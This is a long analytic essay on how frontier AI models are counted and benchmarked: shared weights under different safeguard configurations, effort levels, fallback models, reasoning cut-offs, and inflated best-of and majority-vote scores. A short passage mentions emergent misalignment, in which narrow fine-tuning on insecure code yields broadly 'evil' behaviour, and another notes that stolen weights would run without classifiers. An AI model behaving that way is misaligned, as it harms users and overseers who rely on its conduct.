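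A configuration has no clear boundary, since it could include the date, the server and every word of the prompt. If it included all of these, no two results would ever be about the same configuration. In practice, testers can run a configuration many times and leave out details that make no measurable difference to the average. Scientists make the same kind of judgement when they report the temperature of a laboratory but not the colour of its walls.

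The more serious objection is that the approach postpones the hard question of which configurations should be named or tested. The GPT-5.6 family has 36 combinations. Testing each with and without web search would bring the total to 72, and trying five system prompts would bring it to 360. Nobody will run a full set of safety tests on all 360. Developers could also choose whichever purpose suits them.

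A reasonable rule is that a setting needs its own entry if leaving it out could change the reader's decision. Testers can't always check this by trying only the lowest and highest levels. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 first gave `max` as the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business. Two days later, Anthropic corrected this to `high`, so a tester who tried only `low` and `max` would have missed the best result.

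Sun and colleagues endorse a proposal that the provider of a new model should define its exact boundaries in the documentation. The provider would still choose the boundaries, but outsiders could see and criticise the choice.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic gave one set of weights two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. The system card calls them "two configurations of a new large language model" and confirms that they share the same weights. Fable 5 was for general use and had extra classifiers, programs that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and frontier AI development, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners.

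Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, but whether they behave like one model depends on the subject. Their scores were similar where the classifiers did not intervene. On cybersecurity tasks such as developing exploits, Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 often answered requests sent to Fable 5. When a classifier detected a restricted topic in Anthropic's apps, the request went to Opus 4.8 and the user received a notice. The API blocked such requests by default, but developers could choose to have a fallback model answer them. A user of "Fable 5" could therefore get an answer from Fable's weights, an answer from Opus's, or no answer, depending on the topic and the product. A cybersecurity score for Fable 5 in this arrangement reflects the classifier and any fallback model as well as Fable's weights.

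The shared weights matter most if the safeguards fail. Anthropic judged that a determined, well-resourced state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Fable's classifiers are separate from the weights, so a thief could run the model without them.

At launch, Anthropic argued that Fable 5 would be about as aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. This argument is reasonable for tendencies that training put into the weights, but weaker for requests that trigger a classifier, because another model may answer them. Anthropic did not rely only on this argument, since the system card also includes separate investigations with Fable's safeguards switched on.

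The same document also has the opposite problem, one name for different weights. For its red-teaming and some other biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5 that it had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. It expected this version's relevant capabilities to be broadly similar to the final model's, but did not directly compare the two. The results are useful evidence about Mythos 5, but they come from different weights.

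The successors have the same arrangement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as "sharing identical model weights" and specifies in each section which configuration Anthropic tested. But it describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none. The second description may refer only to the version used for testing, in which case "Mythos 5.1" names more than one configuration.

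Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also differ in ways unrelated to dangerous topics. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, the API checks whether a developer has edited earlier parts of a conversation with Fable 5.1, which can invalidate its stored reasoning. It does not run this check for Mythos 5.1.

"Two configurations of one model" is the most accurate available description, as long as each result is reported with its safeguards and any fallback model.

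### One conversation at two effort levels

A developer can change the effort level partway through a conversation. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 plans a database migration at high effort. The developer then inserts an otherwise empty system message that sets effort to low, and asks for a one-sentence summary. OpenAI offers a similar option for GPT-6, where a new level applies until the developer changes it again.

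Counting by weights gives one model throughout. This also fits how the computation works. As a language model processes each token, it stores intermediate results that it can use for later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin calculate how much it reuses in Llama 3 70B, an older open-weight model. When the model processes token 101, it can draw on 100 earlier positions through 8 sets of stored results in each of 80 layers:

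8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections

If a user lowered the effort level partway through a conversation, a model that kept the same weights could reuse the results it had computed at high effort. A model with different weights would have to process the earlier text again, because the stored results depend on the weights that produced them.

Developers notice this difference in their bills, because providers keep such results in a prompt cache and charge less when a request can reuse them. Martin notes that Claude's prompt cache belongs to a specific model. A change of effort can also make the cache unusable, even though the model stays the same. Changing the effort field for the whole request alters the beginning of the prompt, so the stored results after that point no longer match. Inserting a new effort level later in the conversation leaves the earlier text unchanged, so the cached results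 for it can still be used. A changing timestamp near the start of a prompt can also break the cache, so a broken cache is not a sign of a new model.

Preserved reasoning also does not prove that the model is the same. Fable 5.1 can use the stored reasoning of earlier Claude models, so a conversation that moves from Claude Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 keeps its reasoning. When a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5, the API removes Fable 5.1's reasoning before Opus 5 receives the conversation, and by default it does not report the removal. The reasoning remains valid if only the effort level changes.

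The philosophical accounts disagree about whether a change of weights brings in a new conversation partner, but on either account a change of effort alone would not. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, so the same partner can continue even if a router switches to another model. Beckmann and Butlin favour the view that each model taking part in the conversation is a separate partner.

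Asking the model would not resolve the disagreement. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) studies what happens when researchers change what a model says "I" refers to. Its five options include the weights "wherever and however" they run and a single process running a single conversation. If researchers can change the model's answer, that answer is weak evidence about which option is right.

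Counting models by behaviour works badly here. The summary comes from Fable 5.1 at low effort, but its quality depends partly on a plan written at high effort. A tester who recorded the whole conversation as a low-effort result might overestimate what low effort can do, and recording it as high effort would also be wrong. It is more useful to record one model, with an effort level for each turn.

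### One model that learned from several

Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from nine specialist models. Counting by weights gives nine models before distillation and one after it. Counting by behaviour could still give nine after distillation if K3 closely reproduces how each specialist behaves.

Suppose another developer trains three specialist models, one each for low, medium and high effort. It could distil them into one model, or keep all three and send each request to the specialist for the chosen level. Users would see the same menu either way, and might not notice any difference in the answers. Those who care only about the answers can treat the two products as equivalent.

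The developer's testers need to know whether the effort levels share weights. Retraining the low-effort model leaves the high-effort one unchanged if the two are separate specialists, but in the distilled version it changes weights that all three levels use. Wang and colleagues found that thinking behaviour can leak into direct answers when one model learns both. Beckmann and Butlin describe a more alarming effect, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code leads to broadly "evil" behaviour in unrelated contexts. These findings do not show that every update to a distilled model will spread between effort levels, but they are a good reason to test all levels after each update.

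### A small model that matches a large one

Suppose a small model at high effort and a large one at low effort both solve 80 of 100 programming problems. People would normally call them different models, but counting strictly by behaviour would make them one model if this were the only test.

Results for each problem might distinguish the two models. Each fails on 20 problems, and these could be entirely different problems. Both would then succeed on only 60, and exactly one would succeed on each of the other 40. In a lesson on effort settings, Anthropic gives the example of a company asking why customers left. A smaller model at high effort finds patterns but misses a price change that distorts the analysis, while a frontier model at medium effort accounts for it. Anthropic sells both kinds of model, and its example is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it shows how models with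 similar test scores could differ in practice.

Even if the two models solved the same problems, they could perform differently at other settings. The large model has several effort levels above the one tested, while the small one may be close to its limit. A buyer who plans to use only these settings may reasonably choose the cheaper or faster option. Someone assessing what a determined user could get the models to do has to know which weights produced each score and test the large model again at higher effort.

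## Benchmark scores for a model with several settings

A model with five effort levels can get five different scores on the same benchmark. The full result is a curve, with the score on one axis and the tokens, cost or time per task on the other. A published score is usually one point on that curve.

### One model, five scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and ranks them, combines several benchmarks into a single number, its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results for OpenAI's model:

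| Effort | Score | Output tokens for the whole index (millions) | Minutes per task | Seconds until the answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3 |
| medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 | 6 |
| high | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 | 37 |
| xhigh | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 | 97 |
| max | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 | 200 |

The median score among models in a similar price range is 44. Astra scores slightly below that at low effort and far above it at max. At medium, its default level, it scores 52, not the 57 shown at the top of the page.

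The score gains between settings are very uneven. Going from low to medium adds 9 points and takes 3.5 more minutes per task, while going from xhigh to max adds 2 points and takes almost 10 more minutes. Going from high to xhigh doesn't change the score, although the model writes about a quarter more tokens.

The curve's apparent steepness also depends on what is plotted on the other axis. From the low setting to max, Astra's output tokens increase 5.3-fold and its time per task 6.2-fold, but its cost per task only 4.4-fold, from $1.42 to $6.24. Cost probably grows more slowly because it also includes input tokens, which outnumber output tokens by about 31 to 1 at max.

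Time is the least stable of these measures, since it depends on how busy the servers are. Another page from Artificial Analysis gives Astra 22.2 minutes per task at max instead of 19.2, with the same score and the same number of tokens. Anthropic avoids this problem in some of its own tests by calculating the time, dividing the token counts by fixed reference speeds and adding the time the tools took.

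Anthropic used this method to compare one agent with a team of ten on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The team scored 4.2 percentage points higher and finished 2.7 times faster, but used more tokens. The team is therefore clearly better on a chart of score against time, but not on a chart of score against tokens, where its higher score comes with higher token use.

Developers sometimes publish the time per task alongside the score themselves. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task in a simulation, against 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Including the times rules out the possibility that Astra scored higher only because it worked longer.

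Claude Fable 5.1's settings span a wider range. At the model's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its five effort levels used from 13.1 million to 143.7 million output tokens, an 11-fold difference, and scored from 58 to 66 points. Going from xhigh to max raised the score from 65 to 66 and the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

### The FrontierCode results

FrontierCode tests whether a model can write code that a project's maintainers would accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The hardest 100 tasks form the Main set, and the hardest 50 form the Diamond set. The projects' maintainers wrote the grading criteria. A solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero, and the others get a weighted score for quality.

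Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 compares three models at xhigh effort:

| Model at xhigh | Diamond score | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.7% | 25.5% |

Effort labels do not match across models, so the card's plot of pass rates at every level against average output tokens allows a fairer comparison. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 at medium effort outperformed every other model at every effort level. This is much stronger evidence than the table, because no setting would have put either of the other two models ahead of Fable 5 at medium effort or above.

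GPT-5.5 had little to gain from more effort on the Diamond tasks. Lu and colleagues report that its best score at any level was 6.3%, so no two of its settings can differ by more than 6.3 points. Its best level seems not to have been xhigh, where it scored 5.7%. But GPT-5.5 used up to four times fewer tokens than Opus 4.8, and Lu and colleagues consider its trade-off between cost and score better than that of Opus 4.8, a view that a buyer with many easier tasks might reasonably share.

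### When more effort does not help

Some curves are flat because the model's scores are already near the maximum. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored 98.3% at low effort and 99.8% at medium, high and xhigh. Its average attempt grew from about 42,000 tokens at low to 100,000 at xhigh. Only one proof in 240 attempts lost marks from more than one judge, a low-effort attempt at Problem 6 in which the model proved a restricted case and declined to claim a full solution. These results don't show how medium and xhigh compare on harder problems, where the difference might be large.

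On other benchmarks, scores fall above a certain effort level, as Fable 5's did on Vending-Bench. In version 2 of the test, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to find suppliers, negotiate by email, manage stock and set prices. Its score is the final bank balance. Anthropic ran Fable 5 at every effort level, and the model's best result was $5,680.26, at high. The older Opus 4.8 finished with slightly more, $5,787.43. Anthropic doesn't explain the drop after high or give balances for the other levels, so the drop could be small or partly luck.

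LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, which collects programming benchmark scores from Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first on version 1.1 with 54.6 at medium effort, the best of the levels Cognition published. Claude Opus 5 is second with 53.4, also at medium, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at max. Medium effort may score best because FrontierCode penalises patches that change more than the task requires, and a model that works longer has more opportunities to tidy up code it wasn't asked to change. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

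Time limits can also lower scores, because a model that runs out of time on a task gets zero even if it would have solved the task with ten more minutes. In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at xhigh effort, one harness (the software that lets the model act on a task) timed out 2.7 times as often as another because of how it waited for commands to finish. Anthropic switched to the harness with fewer timeouts and reported its own models' scores at high effort.

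### Stopping a model before it finishes

If a deadline cuts off the reasoning, a model can do much worse at a higher effort level than at a lower one. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, measured this on 198 questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options. They stopped a model after a fixed number of reasoning tokens, closed its reasoning block and checked which answer option it gave the highest probability. If the model had already finished, they used the answer it gave.

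For Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro, this produced a curve within a single setting:

| Reasoning stopped after | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 50.4% |
| 512 tokens | 60.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 70.8% |
| 8,192 tokens | 76.6% |
| no limit | 76.8% |

The partial reasoning carried information about the question. When the researchers replaced it with reasoning of the same length about a different question, accuracy fell by about 18 points.

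They then compared the effort levels of the two gpt-oss models. If the low-effort run on a question finished after 600 tokens, for example, they stopped the high-effort run on the same question at 600 tokens and compared the two answers. The answers from completed low- and medium-effort reasoning were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than those from the shortened high-effort runs, depending on the model, the test and the effort level.

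Lower effort mainly makes the model commit to an answer sooner, and the results don't show that it makes each token of reasoning better. At a fixed limit of 512 tokens, most of its advantage came from runs that had already finished at lower effort but not at high effort. Where both runs were still going, the differences were smaller and went in both directions. High effort could reach a higher final accuracy when it had time to finish.

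Asking for brevity in the prompt had a weaker effect. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to be concise and gave it a token limit, which shortened its reasoning by 12 to 17% without consistently improving its answers at a given cut-off. Raising the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens only increased the median length on GPQA Diamond from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. Telling the model to be concise and prioritize an early usable answer raised MMLU-Pro accuracy at a 512-token cut-off from 59.7% to 63.5%, partly because more runs had finished and partly because the unfinished ones were somewhat better. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was about one point and may have been chance.

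The paper recommends reporting four results separately: how often a model finishes correctly before a deadline, how good its answer is if someone stops it early, how unfinished runs compare with each other, and how much probability it gives the correct answer. The last matters because models that were wrong after a short time were often very confident, so confidence is a poor signal that it is safe to stop. The main comparisons used multiple-choice questions and fairly small open-weight models, so the size of the effect may differ for an agent that works for hours. But in any test with a time or token limit, a tight limit can reverse the ranking of effort levels.

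### How evaluators list the settings

Artificial Analysis gives every setting its own row and calls each one a model. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* describes a release that "offers 5 models", which are the five effort levels. *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* counts two models with five levels each as ten models. The company also plots scores against cost and tokens.

When a ranking lists each setting separately, one model can take several of the top places and also appear below its competitors. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the three highest levels of Opus 5 took the first three places on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that rates models by comparing their results in pairs. At medium, Opus 5 had a rating of 1470, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol at max. At low, it had a rating of 1223, slightly below the open-weight model GLM-5.2 at max.

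Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates the setting from the model. In its data table, identifiers such as `glm-5.2_max`, `claude-fable-5_max` and `claude-fable-5_xhigh` end with the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 has five rows: one without thinking, three with budgets of 32,000, 64,000 and 120,000 tokens, and one at max. All five have the same model name. They also have the same score of 155.55 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of ability, because Epoch gives that score to the model and not to each row. For the same reason, GPT-5.5 has the same index score in its low and xhigh rows, even though it may not perform equally well at the two settings.

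Pro versions are an exception. GPT-5.5 Pro has its own entry in the index, with a score of 161.29, compared with 158.63 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI sold it under a separate identifier, but that does not mean its weights differ from GPT-5.5's.

Epoch AI also republishes results from other benchmarks and keeps each benchmark's rule for handling effort levels. The chart in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* shows each model at its best-performing effort level, and only the downloadable data records which level that was. FrontierCode's creators run each model five times at every available level, average the five scores for each level, and report the highest average. On CursorBench, which the company behind the code editor Cursor built from real programming sessions, most models appear once per effort level, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark of 34 programming and research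 tasks, each up to 20 hours long, in which every model runs at its maximum effort.

Vals AI, which tests models on professional tasks such as legal and financial work, has one page per model. Its page *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the compute effort as "max" among the test settings. The *Claude Opus 4.5* page on Princeton University's HAL leaderboard gives the model 77.78% on CORE-Bench Hard at a cost of $87.16. It marks the result as on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other result on the list is both cheaper and better.

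| Listing | One entry for each | Effort behind the score | Also given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | setting | stated in the name | cost, tokens, speed |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | model, with its settings in the data | several | range of uncertainty |
| FrontierCode | model | the best-performing level | pass rate |
| CursorBench | setting, for most models | stated | cost, tokens, steps |
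| FrontierSWE v2 | model | the maximum | cost, time |
| Vals AI | model | max, for Fable 5 | token prices, latency |

Reporting a model's "best" score can give a different result from reporting its score at the "maximum" setting. On FrontierCode 1.1, Opus 5.5 scores best at medium effort, and running it at max costs more and gives a lower score.

Developers' own tables often mix rules for choosing which effort setting to report. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares five models at their "highest-available effort unless otherwise noted". On FrontierCode 2.0, according to the notes, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at xhigh and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium. Fable 5.2 also has a max level, but readers cannot tell whether it scored lower there or was not tested.

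Even when a row names the setting, its score is comparable only with scores from the same version of the test. Fable 5.1 at max scored 66 on the Intelligence Index on 1 September 2026. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 53, level with GPT-6 Astra, and under version 5.0 of the index it has 49. Artificial Analysis has changed the set of tests in the index. Max was one point ahead of xhigh at launch and is now one point behind it.

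### Labels that name a second model

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a model as "Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)". "Adaptive Reasoning" is Fable 5's thinking mode and "Max Effort" is its effort level. "Opus 4.8 Fallback" refers to a separate model, with different weights, that could answer requests flagged by Fable 5's classifiers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of the index's tasks, mostly scientific questions, and scored the combination 64.9.

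The long label is awkward but accurate. It becomes misleading when other sites copy it as if it were a product name. Dataconomy's *Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)* (2026) uses the whole label as its title and calls it "a model by Anthropic". The page also gives scores of 926% on GPQA and 533% on Humanity's Last Exam, presumably 92.6% and 53.3% with the decimal points missing.

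For Fable 5.1, the label became "Default Fallback", which is less informative. Artificial Analysis reports that the default sent flagged requests to either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, which produced about 4% of the output tokens at launch. Anthropic could later change the default while the label stayed the same.

How an evaluator counts the flagged requests can affect a score more than the effort level does. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* compares several approaches, including two sets of scores that Vals AI published for Fable 5. One set included Opus 4.8's answers, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank on that benchmark from second to 94th.

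Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, instead reports the two models' results separately. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required all prompts to be retained for 30 days, and ARC Prize did not want to hand over its private questions.

Anthropic's own results show that safeguards can lower a model's benchmark score even when the weights are identical. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, with both at high effort, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts switching to Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, where a model has to reconstruct a program from its compiled form, because the safeguard classifiers block that kind of task.

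The blended score measures the performance a customer gets with fallback, while counting refusals as failures measures what a developer gets without it. Neither score shows what Fable 5's weights can do on the flagged questions. A tester would need access to Mythos 5 to measure that.

### A ranking that depends on the budget

Two models with three settings each are enough to show why a single ranking can mislead. The numbers are invented:

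| Setting | Model A: score | Model A: cost per task | Model B: score | Model B: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 50 | $0.10 | 58 | $0.20 |
| medium | 62 | $0.30 | 60 | $0.40 |
| high | 66 | $1.00 | 61 | $0.80 |

A buyer who can spend at most $0.20 per task can choose A at low, which scores 50 points, or B at low, which scores 58, so B is better. At $0.30, the buyer can also afford A at medium, which scores 62 and puts A ahead. A stays ahead at every higher budget, although its lead shrinks to one point at $0.80, when B's best setting becomes affordable, and grows to five at $1.00.

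A leaderboard that ranks models by their best scores would put A first, 66 to 61, which would mislead the buyer with $0.20. A leaderboard that tests every model at low effort would put B first, which would mislead almost everyone else. Using the same effort label for both models does not make the comparison fair, because "low" costs twice as much on B as on A.

Plotting all six settings gives a better answer. A at medium is cheaper and better than B at medium or high, so neither of those B settings is worth buying. B still belongs on the list because its weakest setting lies on the frontier, along with all three of A's settings. The best choice among these four depends on the budget.

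Real curves can cross in this way too. When Opus 5 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it beat Fable 5 at lower cost, but that its lower effort levels scored slightly below the GPT-5.6 family at the same cost. By contrast, all of Astra's effort levels were on the cost frontier at launch, and at max effort it matched Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

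Reporting each model's best setting also tends to favor lucky scores, because every measured score contains some luck and the evaluator is picking the highest of several. Even with the same harness and effort level, GPT-5.5 at xhigh scored 81% on Terminal-Bench when the leaderboard's maintainers ran it and 83% when Anthropic did.

Suppose a model has five settings, each with a true score of 60. Each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The evaluator might measure 58.1, 61.0, 59.4, 62.6 and 58.9. These scores average 60, but the leaderboard shows the highest, 62.6.

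The average size of this effect follows from a standard result. The largest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.163 standard deviations above the mean:

expected best score = 60 + 1.163 × 2 ≈ 62.3

The published score is therefore about 2.3 points too high on average, even though every individual measurement was fair. The bias grows with the number of settings:

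| Equally good settings | Average overstatement with an error of 2 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 |

A model with six effort levels would score about 0.8 points higher than an equally good one with three, just because it had more chances at a lucky score. Neighbouring models on many leaderboards differ by less than that.

This example is close to the worst case. If one setting is truly 10 points better than the rest, it will almost always score highest, and its score will hardly be inflated. Averaging repeated runs also reduces the overstatement. If a single run has an error of 2 points, averaging five runs, as FrontierCode does, reduces the error to about 0.9 points and the overstatement to about 1 point.

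Small differences between settings may still not be meaningful. Five runs on the 50 Diamond tasks make 250 attempts, each worth at most 0.4 points. The gap between GPT-5.5's 5.7% at xhigh and its best score of 6.3% could come from two attempts, which is too little evidence to advise developers against xhigh.

To keep luck from inflating the best setting's score, an evaluator can choose the setting with one set of runs and report its score from another. For example, they could run each level five times to find the best one, then run that level five more times and publish only the new average. This takes far fewer runs than repeating the test at every level.

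### One row per model or one row per setting

A list with one row per model is easier to read, and third place on it means that two other models scored higher. When each setting has its own row, the two rows above third place may both be settings of one rival model, or of the same model. A developer that offers six settings also takes up more rows than one that offers three. The shorter list is better for readers who only want to know which companies are ahead.

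Every rule for choosing which setting represents a model has a drawback. Reporting the best score introduces selection bias and hides how much that setting costs to run. Using the maximum setting is simple and leaves less room for selecting favorable results, but it understates the performance of a model that does better at medium. The default setting is closest to what many users get, but companies choose defaults for commercial reasons and change them.

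Reporting every setting in its own row means the evaluator doesn't have to choose one, and buyers can look for the one they can afford. It is also the only format in which a reader would notice that Astra scored the same at high and xhigh. However, testing every setting costs much more, and it doesn't remove selection bias, because a reader who looks only at a model's highest score is making the same selection that the evaluator avoided.

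A leaderboard can combine the two formats by grouping settings under each model's name, showing the score and cost of each setting, and ranking the models at a budget chosen before the test. In the invented example, B would rank first at a budget of $0.20 per task, and A would rank first at $0.30. Epoch AI's table already groups settings by model, and Artificial Analysis already lists costs.

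## Capability claims and the setting behind them

A leaderboard usually shows the setting beside the score. By the time people repeat the result, it has often shrunk to "the model can do X", which can mean four different things depending on how much computation the model had:

| "The model can do X ..." | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| at its default setting | runs with the effort level left unset, in a named product or API, on a stated date |
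| at its highest public setting | runs at a level customers can select, under the limits they face, with the cost |
| in a pro or multi-agent mode | the name of the mode, or the number of runs and how the tester combined them |
| with compute no customer can buy | the amount of computation, how the tester chose the final answer, and a clear statement that it is not for sale |

Evidence for one of these claims sometimes supports another. If a model solves a problem at default effort, its weights are clearly capable of solving it, and the model will usually still succeed with a larger budget. Success after a thousand attempts is only weak evidence that the model would succeed in one attempt at default effort. A model that fails with an enormous budget will probably fail at default effort too, but a failure at default effort doesn't show that the model would fail with a larger budget. The exceptions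 are tests such as Vending-Bench, where scores can fall at higher effort.

### o3 before and after its release

OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024, four months before it released a model of that name. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its results on 100 private puzzles at two levels of compute:

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
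| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

Dividing the tokens by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 per attempt in both columns, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Using about 170 times as many tokens raised the score by 12 points. ARC Prize did not report how OpenAI got from 1,024 attempts to an answer.

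At the time, no customer could buy access to the setting that scored 87.5%. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quotes a note from the original page saying that pricing and availability were still undecided. The dollar figures in the table are later estimates based on o3-pro's price. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

ARC Prize tested o3 again when it went on sale in April 2025. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at low effort and 53% at medium on the same kind of private puzzles. The drop from the preview's 75.7% may not be due to compute alone. OpenAI confirmed that the preview's level of compute was not available in the released product, and also that the released o3 was a different model. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. It had not directly trained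 the released model on that set, and had fine-tuned it for chat and other products.

The April results can't separate these causes. Doing so would require running the preview at the released model's settings, or the released model with 1,024 attempts per puzzle. Only the two December results isolate the effect of compute, because they used the same model. The 87.5% score doesn't describe the o3 that customers could buy, which had different weights and a different compute budget.

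For the charts on its o3 and o4-mini launch page, OpenAI evaluated all models at high effort, the highest public setting. A ChatGPT subscriber who chose plain "o4-mini" instead of "o4-mini-high" should therefore not have expected the scores shown.

Capability claims also need to include the share of runs that finished. When ARC Prize tried to test o3 at high effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give a score of about 30%. ARC Prize published neither figure as a score, because the puzzles o3 answered tended to be the easier ones.

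### A majority vote beside a single attempt

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (February 2025) reported that the company's new reasoning model had scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". Cons@64 means that the model attempts each problem 64 times and its most common answer is scored.

xAI's chart compared this with OpenAI's o3-mini-high, but showed no 64-attempt score for that model. An OpenAI employee complained about the omission, according to LatestLY. Igor Babuschkin of xAI called the allegations "completely wrong" and replied that xAI had used OpenAI's own method.

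Babuschkin was right that the method was not new, since OpenAI had published a consensus score for o1 based on 64 attempts. The comparison was still unfair, because only one of the two models was scored by consensus. Data Phoenix (2025) gives Grok 3 another score of 77.3, apparently for single attempts. If so, consensus voting raised its score by 16 points.

Voting across a model's attempts can help a great deal on the AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If a model gets a problem right in 24 of 64 attempts and its 40 wrong answers are spread over many different numbers, the right answer wins the vote even though most attempts were wrong.

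Pressing xAI's "Think" button did not give users the setup behind the 93.3% score. The launch post mentioned no 64-attempt option, and the API that would let developers build one had not yet been released. Once it arrived, a developer could pay for 64 attempts and take the vote among the answers with a few lines of code, though xAI did not sell this as a product.

Anthropic labelled a similar result more clearly when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same month. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the model scored 63.7% in ordinary single attempts and 70.3% in a "high compute" version. For the higher score, Anthropic generated several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and had a scoring model choose among the rest. A customer could copy the first two steps but would need a scoring model for the third. Both scores use the 489 of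 500 tasks that worked on Anthropic's systems. The official leaderboard counts the other 11 as failures, which would lower the single-attempt score to about 62.3%. Comparing that figure with 70.3% would overstate the benefit of the extra compute.

Another kind of score counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. The four-attempt score is useful to someone who can recognise the successful attempt, such as a person trying to break into a computer, who finds out quickly whether an attack works. A client with four legal opinions may not know which one is correct.

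Capability claims about multi-agent modes can be hard to check. Scientific American reported that Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam by itself and 38.6% with tools, while the multi-agent Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4%. Tools therefore account for most of the gap between 25.4% and 44.4%. xAI was already selling Heavy when Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* examined Grok 4, but Heavy had no API, so outsiders could not easily run whole benchmarks on it.

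xAI's later tables treat competitors better. For Grok 4.6 in August 2026, it showed other companies' models at the best result they had reported or that was publicly available, as Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* describes. Seven of the ten best scores in that table belonged to competitors.

### Which settings a launch table compares

Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 has several exceptions to its highest-effort rule, and some columns include scores from other models or with different safeguards:

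| Model | Exceptions to "highest-available effort" | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | xhigh on FrontierCode 2.0, high on the Remote Labor Index | Mythos 5.2 scores for cybersecurity and protein design |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | xhigh on FrontierCode 2.0 | Mythos 5.1 scores for the same subjects |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | none marked | safeguards off for the same subjects |
| GPT-6 Astra | none marked | GPT-6 Cyber on one cybersecurity test |
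| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium on FrontierCode 2.0 | none marked |

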